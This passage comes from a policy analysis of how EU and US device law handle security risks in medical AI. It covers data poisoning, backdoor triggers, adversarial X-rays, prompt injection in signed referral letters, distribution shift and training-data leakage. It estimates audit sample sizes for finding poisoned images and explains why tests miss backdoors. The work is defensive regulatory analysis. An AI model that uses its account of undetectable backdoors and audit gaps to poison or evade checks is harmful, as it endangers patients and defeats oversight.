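A company whose device has no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if the risk is low or moderate. The FDA then defines a new device type and can attach special controls, which apply to every later device of that type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists such an order for software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. Its special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could also use special controls to require tests against adversarial examples, but only one device type at a time. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

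The FDA generally doesn't assess a company's quality system when it reviews a 510(k) application. It can inspect the company separately. Since February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the standard that device makers in the EU also follow. But a reviewer who sees only the application may learn little about who could add images to the training data.

### Binding duties under section 524B

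Congress added section 524B to the Act in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The FDA interprets this broadly. A device with a USB port counts even if its maker never meant it to go online, so nearly every X-ray reader would qualify. The company must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, with procedures for disclosing them;
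- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

These duties are binding, although the FDA's guidance on them is not. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, links the duties to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it. However, the duties start with an application to the FDA, so a company can keep selling an older device without meeting them as long as it never changes the device enough to need a new application.

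The section suits conventional software better than learned models. A patch usually replaces faulty code, but faulty code is rarely why a model misreads adversarial examples. The company could also argue that the weakness isn't "unacceptable" because competing models share it. A bill of materials that named the underlying model would help hospitals find affected products after someone had discovered a backdoor in the model, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the backdoor.

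The guidance has a more specific weakness in how it treats retrained models. The FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone as an example. That makes sense for a corrected formula, but a company that retrains a model on new images could describe the update the same way, and retraining is when poisoned images get in. The FDA does intend to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask where the images came from.

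The FDA recommends that devices check whether incoming data come from a trusted source and whether anyone has altered them on the way. Signed scans, for example, would expose the kind of tampering in the *CT-GAN* test. But as the FDA points out, cryptographic checks don't establish that data are valid. A genuine clinic can send a correctly signed referral letter that contains a malicious instruction.

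### Draft advice on poisoning, evasion, leakage and drift

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI devices on 7 January 2025. It put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027. The guidance is still a draft, labeled "Not for implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

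| Risk | What an attacker might do | Controls the FDA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add fake or altered training data | Authenticate and clean data, look for anomalies, check file integrity, use adversarial training |
| Model evasion | Alter inputs so that the model misclassifies them | Adversarial training, strict checks on inputs |
| Data leakage | Gain access to training data or patients' inputs | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details |
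| Performance drift | Shift the input data gradually | Continuous monitoring of performance |

The examples also include model inversion, model stealing, deliberate overfitting, and bias that an attacker introduces or amplifies. They do not include prompt injection, although the FDA does not present the list as complete.

Some of the suggested controls are weaker than they look. An integrity check compares a file with an earlier fingerprint of it, so it detects images altered after the company took the fingerprint, but not images that were already mislabelled when they arrived. Removing names from training notes leaves other identifying details that a language model can repeat.

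The FDA's minimum tests are a bigger problem. It asks for at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. But an adversarial X-ray is a well-formed file, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. A company could therefore run both tests without trying the fast gradient attack, which costs a few dollars to automate. The company would still have to explain why its tests suit the model's risks, which gives a careful reviewer grounds to ask for more. Abtahi and colleagues find that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness.

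Companies can also find detailed guidance on threat models for machine-learning devices in AAMI CR515:2025, cited in Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

The FDA also discusses drift that happens without an attacker, for example when the mix of patients, the prevalence of a disease or the behaviour of users changes. It concedes that testing before sale may not fully control these risks. It adds that clinicians may not notice a decline in performance when a model predicts future events, because the clinician who sees the prediction may not be the one who sees the outcome. The draft therefore recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale. But the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan in a 510(k) application unless it is a special control for that type of device, so most makers of AI devices can choose whether to offer one.

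Before a model is sold, the FDA wants its results broken down by hospital and equipment brand, as well as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The breakdown could reveal a model that works on only one scanner. However, each group doesn't have to be large enough for firm conclusions unless the company makes a specific claim about it. If a model finds 16 of 20 cancers on one brand of scanner, its true sensitivity there could be from about 56% to 94%.

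The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it proposed assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach. An agent that can order tests would rank high on independence, which is sensible given what a hidden instruction could make it do. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*), and Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

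### Updates approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get later updates approved as part of its original application. According to Fox's *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, the FDA will not require a new application for the changes the plan covers. Unlike the general guidance on AI devices, the guidance on these plans is final. The FDA finalised it on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

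Suppose a company applies to sell an X-ray reader that works with scanners from two manufacturers, and expects to add a third manufacturer's scanners later. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The company describes the change in its application. It will retrain the model on images from the new scanners and keep the intended use the same.
2. It specifies the test, which uses 400 X-rays with pneumonia from hospitals that supplied no training images. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%. By the usual approximation, the new version must find at least 353 of the 400.
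3. It assesses what could go wrong, such as lower accuracy on the old scanners, and explains how the test would reveal it.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and clears the device with it.
5. A year later, the company retrains the model, which finds 357 of the 400. The company records the result, updates the instructions and releases the new version. With 350, it could not have released that version under the plan.

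If the company wanted the software to detect tuberculosis as well, it would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

The pass mark in this plan is fairly strict, since a version with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass only about 4% of the time. But if only 50 of the 400 images came from the new scanners, the model could find 322 of the 350 pneumonias on the old scanners (92%) and just 35 of the 50 on the new ones (70%), for a total of 357, which is enough to pass. It would have failed on the scanners the update was meant for, so the plan needs a separate pass mark for them. The test would also miss a backdoor if none of the 400 images carried the trigger. The company could then release a poisoned version without anyone at the FDA having seen the new training images.

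### Decision support outside the device rules

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostics, or patterns such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports health professionals, not patients, in decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
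- it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition. A program that warns of a drug interaction and shows the rule behind the warning can meet all four. A language model that recommends a drug is harder to classify. It can cite a guideline, but its recommendation may not be based on that guideline, so a doctor who checks the guideline has not necessarily reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

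The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, which encouraged developers to offer a list of options. In its January 2026 revision, the agency said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Congress did not change the law, so the FDA could reverse this policy. A sepsis alert is probably still a device, because a nurse who must respond urgently has little time to review its basis.

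The change is easier to defend than it may seem, because a list of options does not clearly protect against automation bias, given how radiologists responded to ranked diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The larger problem is that more software avoids FDA review. The requirements of section 524B also do not apply to software that is not a device, however many hospitals use it.

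The question of how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves arises in the US as well as the EU. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

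### Voluntary guidance from the health sector

The Health Sector Coordinating Council brings health-care organisations together to work on shared security problems. Its Cybersecurity Working Group, a coalition of more than 400 organisations, published guidance on AI in November 2025. Tamang reports that the guidance identifies model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats to AI medical devices. The group wants manufacturers to account for these threats when they design their products, and organisations to prepare specific responses to incidents.

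The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals can give it some force by writing its recommendations into purchase contracts. A large hospital group could insist on this more easily than a rural hospital with only one interested supplier. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools. But Tamang notes that the order doesn't mention data poisoning or the manipulation of models.

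### Who checks, when, and with what force

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer before sale | A notified body that the company chooses and pays | Usually the FDA |
| Quality system | Audited before certification and every year after | Generally not assessed in a 510(k) review; separate inspections |
| Poisoning and adversarial examples | Binding law from August 2028, if devices stay in Section A | Draft recommendations |
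| Security patches and list of components | General duty of information security under the MDR | Specific duties in section 524B, already binding |
| Performance after sale | Active monitoring required | Event reports required; monitoring plan usually optional |

Device makers pay the FDA too. Fees from the industries it regulates account for $3.9 billion of the $7.2 billion budget it has requested for fiscal 2027, according to RAPS. But a company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't switch to a more lenient regulator, as it can with notified bodies.

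The difference in legal force between FDA recommendations and the AI Act is smaller in practice than the table suggests. A US company that ignores a recommendation risks a delay while the FDA asks for more data, so many companies will treat even a draft as a requirement. For example, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes developers as "increasingly expected" to monitor for drift. Article 15 of the AI Act will be binding, but a notified body may still accept a weak test. The EU has a clearer advantage after sale because it requires every manufacturer to monitor its devices, while the FDA mostly has to impose that duty on each type of device separately or rely on companies to volunteer.

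## Which failures the rules would catch

The EU's rules on attacks and post-sale monitoring go further than the American ones, so they are the better test of what regulation can catch. The table below assumes that they apply in full to a commercial product, which means that medical devices have stayed in Section A and the company launched the product after August 2028.

Many products won't meet these assumptions. Older ones can stay on sale without the new duties until their makers redesign them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. According to EU guidance summarised by Hogan Lovells, software that a hospital builds for its own use isn't high-risk under Article 6(1) unless a notified body assesses it. But hospitals' own models typically get less security testing than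 those of major vendors, according to Abtahi and colleagues.

| Failure | Prevented | Found before sale | Found in use | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Sometimes, by controls on who adds data | Crude poisoning yes, backdoors rarely | Rarely | Most backdoors |
| Manipulated inputs | Partly, by checks on where inputs come from | Weaknesses yes, for the attacks tested | Rarely | Forged scans, false text from a genuine sender |
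| Distribution shift | Partly, by representative data | Yes, for the settings tested | Yes, if someone looks for missed cases | Shifts at hospitals that check only alerts |
| Data leakage | Partly, by limiting what the model memorises | Yes, if the company attacks its own model | Almost never | Leaks that affect a few unusual patients |

Articles 10 and 17 require the company to document its data sources and to have procedures for collecting and labelling data. Good procedures keep outsiders from poisoning the data, but they don't stop an employee whose job is to contribute images. Scrambled labels lower accuracy, so a model trained on them would probably fail the thresholds the company must set before testing. A model with a backdoor passes because its accuracy is unchanged. Once the product is in use, an error caused by the backdoor's trigger looks like any other error, and the hospital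 has no training data to investigate.

Login checks and signed images prevent tampering with inputs between the scanner and the software. Article 15 names adversarial examples, so the company has to address them before sale. Basic tests cost little, but they measure a weakness without removing it. Once the software is in use, people discover an attack mainly when a radiologist disagrees with the software and someone asks why. A forged tumour misleads both the radiologist and the software, so they don't disagree. Checks on the sender also don't catch a false statement in a letter from a real clinic.

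Training on data from many hospitals prevents some distribution shift, and testing at those hospitals reveals some of what remains. Neither step covers a hospital that differs from all of them. A later loss of accuracy can be detected, but only if someone examines patients for whom the software raised no alert.

The company can limit leakage by removing names, training for less time or choosing a design that memorises less. It can also test for leakage by attacking its own model before sale. A notified body would struggle to run the stronger membership tests without the company's help, because they involve training many models. Even when the average result is good, a few patients' records may be easy to identify. After sale, anyone with a copy of the model can extract data without leaving a trace in the hospital's logs.

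### Finding 250 images among a million

Abtahi and colleagues open their review with a hypothetical case. An insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million, and the resulting software misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Researchers discover the pattern years later.

Suppose a notified body uses its right of access and inspects n images at random. The chance that it draws none of the 250 is approximately

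P(none) = (1 − n/1,000,000)²⁵⁰

The chance of drawing none is about 78% for 1,000 images and about 8% for 10,000. The auditor needs about 11,900 images for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, which would take a radiologist nearly 200 hours at a minute per image.

Even if an audit samples a poisoned image, the reviewer may not recognise it as deliberate. If 2% of the labels are wrong through ordinary mistakes (an invented rate), an audit of 10,000 images contains about 200 such mistakes and two or three poisoned images. A reviewer would probably correct all the labels and move on. If the reviewer had a 10% chance of recognising each poisoned image as deliberate, the audit would expose the attack only about 22% of the time.

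Supplier controls help most by narrowing the search. In another of the review's examples, the million images come from 50 hospitals, and all the poisoned ones come from one hospital that contributed about 20,000. An auditor who suspected that hospital would need to sample only about 240 of its images for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

A record of who uploaded each image would help even without a suspect. Suppose 500 people contributed 2,000 images each, and the insider mislabelled 250. In a sample of 100 images per person, honest contributors would average two wrong labels and the insider about 14. Checking all 50,000 sampled images would be expensive, but nobody would have to recognise the trigger. An insider who used colleagues' logins could defeat the audit.

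Trigger searches such as spectral signatures rely on poisoned images causing much of the variation within their class. If half of the million images are labelled "normal", 250 poisoned images would make up 0.05% of that class, compared with about 9% in Tamang's photographs with 1% poisoning. If the triggers were equally distinctive, the poisoned images would add about 1/160 as much variation here as in Tamang's set. The search might instead pick out something ordinary, such as the brand of scanner. It is still worth running, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the images aren't poisoned.

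Adversarial tests add little protection against this attack, because a model with a backdoor can do as well on them as a clean one. The tests address the second row of the table rather than the first.

A much simpler test may work in the case Abtahi and colleagues describe. The company can check whether the software misses cancers in particular groups by measuring its sensitivity in each group, and Article 10 already requires the company to look for harmful bias. If it found such a gap, it would know not to release the model, even if it never learned that the bias was deliberate.

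The case is also less plausible than it looks, because clean images of patients in the targeted group would counteract the poison. A few hundred poisoned images can be enough when the trigger is a mark that clean images lack. But suppose the set contains 500 correctly labelled early cancers from the targeted group, and the insider adds 250 more early cancers mislabelled as normal. A third of these cancers would then have the wrong label, so a model that fits the data would give them a cancer probability of about 67%, which is above most alert thresholds. The insider would probably need many more images, which would also make the attack easier to find.

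### A scanner that was not in the test

Suppose a company tests its X-ray reader at four hospitals with scanners from two manufacturers. It finds 360 of 400 pneumonias, a sensitivity of 90%, and its specificity is also 90%. The notified body approves it. A fifth hospital buys it and uses a third manufacturer's scanner, which processes images differently. Sensitivity there is only 70%, while specificity stays at 90%. (All of these figures are invented.)

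The fifth hospital takes 40 chest X-rays a day, 5% of which show pneumonia. In 30 days, the software misses 18 of 60 pneumonias instead of the expected six. This is hard to detect from the alerts, because the share of X-rays flagged falls only from 14% to 13%. By the approximation used earlier for falling sensitivity, the hospital would need about 7,300 X-rays, or six months' worth, to detect that change reliably. If a radiologist read every X-ray without seeing the software's output, about 20 confirmed pneumonias would be enough. The hospital sees that many in ten days (400 X-rays).

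Whose duty it is to notice the lower accuracy depends first on the instructions for use. If they name the two scanner brands in the test, the hospital has breached Article 26 by using a different scanner. If they specify only "digital chest X-rays", the company has probably breached Article 13, because a different scanner is a foreseeable reason for lower accuracy. The hospital would still share the responsibility, because it controls the scanner and so has to make sure that the images suit the software's purpose.

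After installation, the hospital must monitor the software as the instructions describe, and the company must actively collect data on its performance. The company is better placed to see the pattern because it can compare scanners across many customers, but it needs confirmed diagnoses from those customers. Neither is explicitly required to have a radiologist read those 400 X-rays independently. If neither the instructions nor the company's monitoring plan includes this check, the hospital and the company could both follow their documents and miss the problem.

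Once the company has reason to think the software no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to take corrective action immediately and inform the other hospitals, so a check at one hospital can protect patients at all of them.

### Certificates for systems that change or move

The scanner case supports a general criticism, that one assessment cannot certify a system that changes or moves.

The law deals well with systems that change. Certificates expire, notified bodies return every year, and an unplanned change that affects compliance requires a new assessment. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the new assessment is required even if only the current user continues to use the modified system.

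The rules are less effective at catching failures when a system moves to a new setting. A new assessment follows a substantial modification, which is a change to the AI system itself. The fifth hospital changed only the system's input data, so no new assessment is required, however different the setting is.

A notified body could close much of this gap without a change in the law. It reviews the instructions as part of the technical documentation, so it could press the company to include a local test before first use and after every change of scanner. Hospitals have to follow the instructions, so the test would be compulsory. Small hospitals might struggle to staff it, but a few hundred extra readings are a small burden compared with 12 additional missed pneumonias a month.

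### Requirements without thresholds

Another criticism is that the law gives assessors no numbers, so they have to improvise. One notified body might inspect 1,000 of the million images and another 10,000. Both could report that they had examined the training data, but by the audit calculation, the first would have a 22% chance of drawing a poisoned image and the second a 92% chance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples but doesn't specify how to test for them. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that EU law lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices.

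The usual argument against a single pass mark is that it would not suit every product. A fixed sample size could also give false confidence. For example, an audit of 10,000 images would have about a 37% chance of missing an attack that used 100 poisoned images.

This is a good argument against universal pass marks, but not against common methods, which the delayed standards are supposed to supply. Article 45 also requires notified bodies that assess similar systems to share relevant information about negative results, and about positive ones on request, which should reduce the differences between their assessments over time. Until the standards are ready, the first companies to apply will get assessments of uneven quality.

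### General-purpose models that manufacturers cannot inspect

A company that builds a clinical assistant on a general-purpose language model can inspect its own fine-tuning examples, but usually not the much larger body of text used to train the base model. A notified body's right to see training data is of limited use here, since the company can't hand over data it doesn't have.

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it the type and origin of the training data and how the data were selected, though the supplier can protect its trade secrets. The supplier might write that the text came from filtered public websites, which wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents in that text.

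A supplier that releases a model under an open licence and publishes its weights doesn't have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The supplier still has to publish a summary of the training content.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the company and its suppliers on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This requirement formally covers suppliers of free general-purpose models but exempts suppliers of other free components. A company that downloads a general-purpose model from a public website may have nobody to negotiate with. A free model made only for reading medical images might not count as general-purpose, and its supplier would then not have to provide the documentation or sign an agreement. This is probably the largest gap for imaging software. In the supply-chain scenario of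 Abtahi and colleagues, 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples in one medical base model affect 50 to 200 institutions.

If a company turns another company's finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk system, the original maker has a separate duty to give that company the necessary information and technical access. The AI Omnibus specified that this includes known failure modes and access for testing. But the original maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

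One reply to the criticism is that the company is responsible for the finished product and can test how it behaves, whatever the training data contained. Tests can catch problems that appear without a trigger, such as widespread misinformation about a drug, if they cover that drug. They can also catch prompt injection and leaks of the company's own fine-tuning data. They don't work for a backdoor, because the company doesn't know which phrase to try. Comparing the model's answers with those from another supplier's model would help a little, but only on inputs that contain the trigger. The "missed" entry in the first row of the table therefore covers more failures for language models than for an image model that a company trained itself.

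### Privacy law and audits for poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law impedes the audits that would expose poisoning, because auditors need to compare records across patients and hospitals. But they concede that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves room for these audits, and describe the obstacles as operational rather than insurmountable.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and, for health data, a further exception. Abtahi and colleagues cite Article 6(1)(f) as the basis, which permits processing for a legitimate interest if the patients' interests don't outweigh it. Checking medical software for sabotage is a strong candidate for such an interest. But public authorities can't rely on this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital may need another one, such as a task in the public interest. The exception they cite, Article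 9(2)(i), covers public health, including the quality and safety of medical devices. It depends on an EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so whether it applies may differ between countries.

Their use of Article 22 is less convincing. That article restricts automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and checking whether someone mislabelled an X-ray is not a decision about the patient. The article could matter if a hospital instead used software to turn away suspected fake patients.

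The European Union's amended AI Act helps in some cases. Article 4a permits companies, and hospitals that use their AI systems, to use sensitive data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. A company investigating poor results in one ethnic group could rely on it and find poisoned images in the process. But the article doesn't mention poisoning, and a general search for backdoors would need another legal basis. Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data, so it can't justify sending records to an outside security firm.

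Official assessors can see training data without depending on the company's goodwill. The Act gives notified bodies access where their task requires it, and Article 74 gives similar access to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Both can use remote connections, so they need not copy patients' records, though the GDPR still applies.

The criticism is strongest for federated learning and voluntary comparisons between hospitals, because no one holds the combined data and each hospital's lawyers may reach a different conclusion. But some checks need little personal data even then. For example, each hospital could re-read a sample of its own images and share only the number of wrong labels per contributor, with codes in place of names. Privacy law makes a poisoning audit slower and more expensive, but it doesn't explain why a company would fail to check its own data.

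### Whether device law is enough

The opposing view is that device law already covers these risks and that a second layer of rules delays useful tools. Olbrechts (2026) makes a version of this case for the trade association MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company with software that detects cancer in tissue samples already has to show clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts argues that a separate conformity procedure for the AI would duplicate this work without making patients safer.

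Article 43 puts the AI requirements into the existing device assessment, so that objection doesn't apply, though it would be a good one against a separate procedure. Olbrechts also wants legislators to write specific AI requirements into device law, modelled on those in the AI Act. Device law wouldn't need these additions if it already covered the risks fully.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, by three academics, argues that device law doesn't fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients, and that the law places no comparable duties on hospitals. The German Medical Association also raised the point about hospitals. That point is the stronger one, because a notified body can already ask about bias but can't require a hospital to monitor its own scanner.

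Removing the AI Act would affect some of the table's four rows more than others. Testing for distribution shift before sale would stay much the same, because device law already requires clinical evidence. Data protection law would still apply to leaks. Protection against poisoning and manipulated inputs would depend more on how a reviewer interpreted "state of the art". The explicit right to see training data would disappear, as would the duties on hospitals, which matter most when accuracy falls after installation.

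If a tool helped each of 50 hospitals find 20 more cancers a year, delaying it by six months would leave 500 cancers undetected or found later. But the checks need not take long. An AI agent can run basic attacks for about ten dollars, and a hospital can collect 400 X-rays in ten days. Long delays are more likely to come from unfinished standards and a shortage of assessors who understand AI. Olbrechts acknowledges that not all notified bodies have the necessary skills and supports investment in them. That investment would shorten the wait under either law. Removing the AI requirements would also shorten it, but partly by leaving hospitals to discover backdoors and faulty scanner settings.
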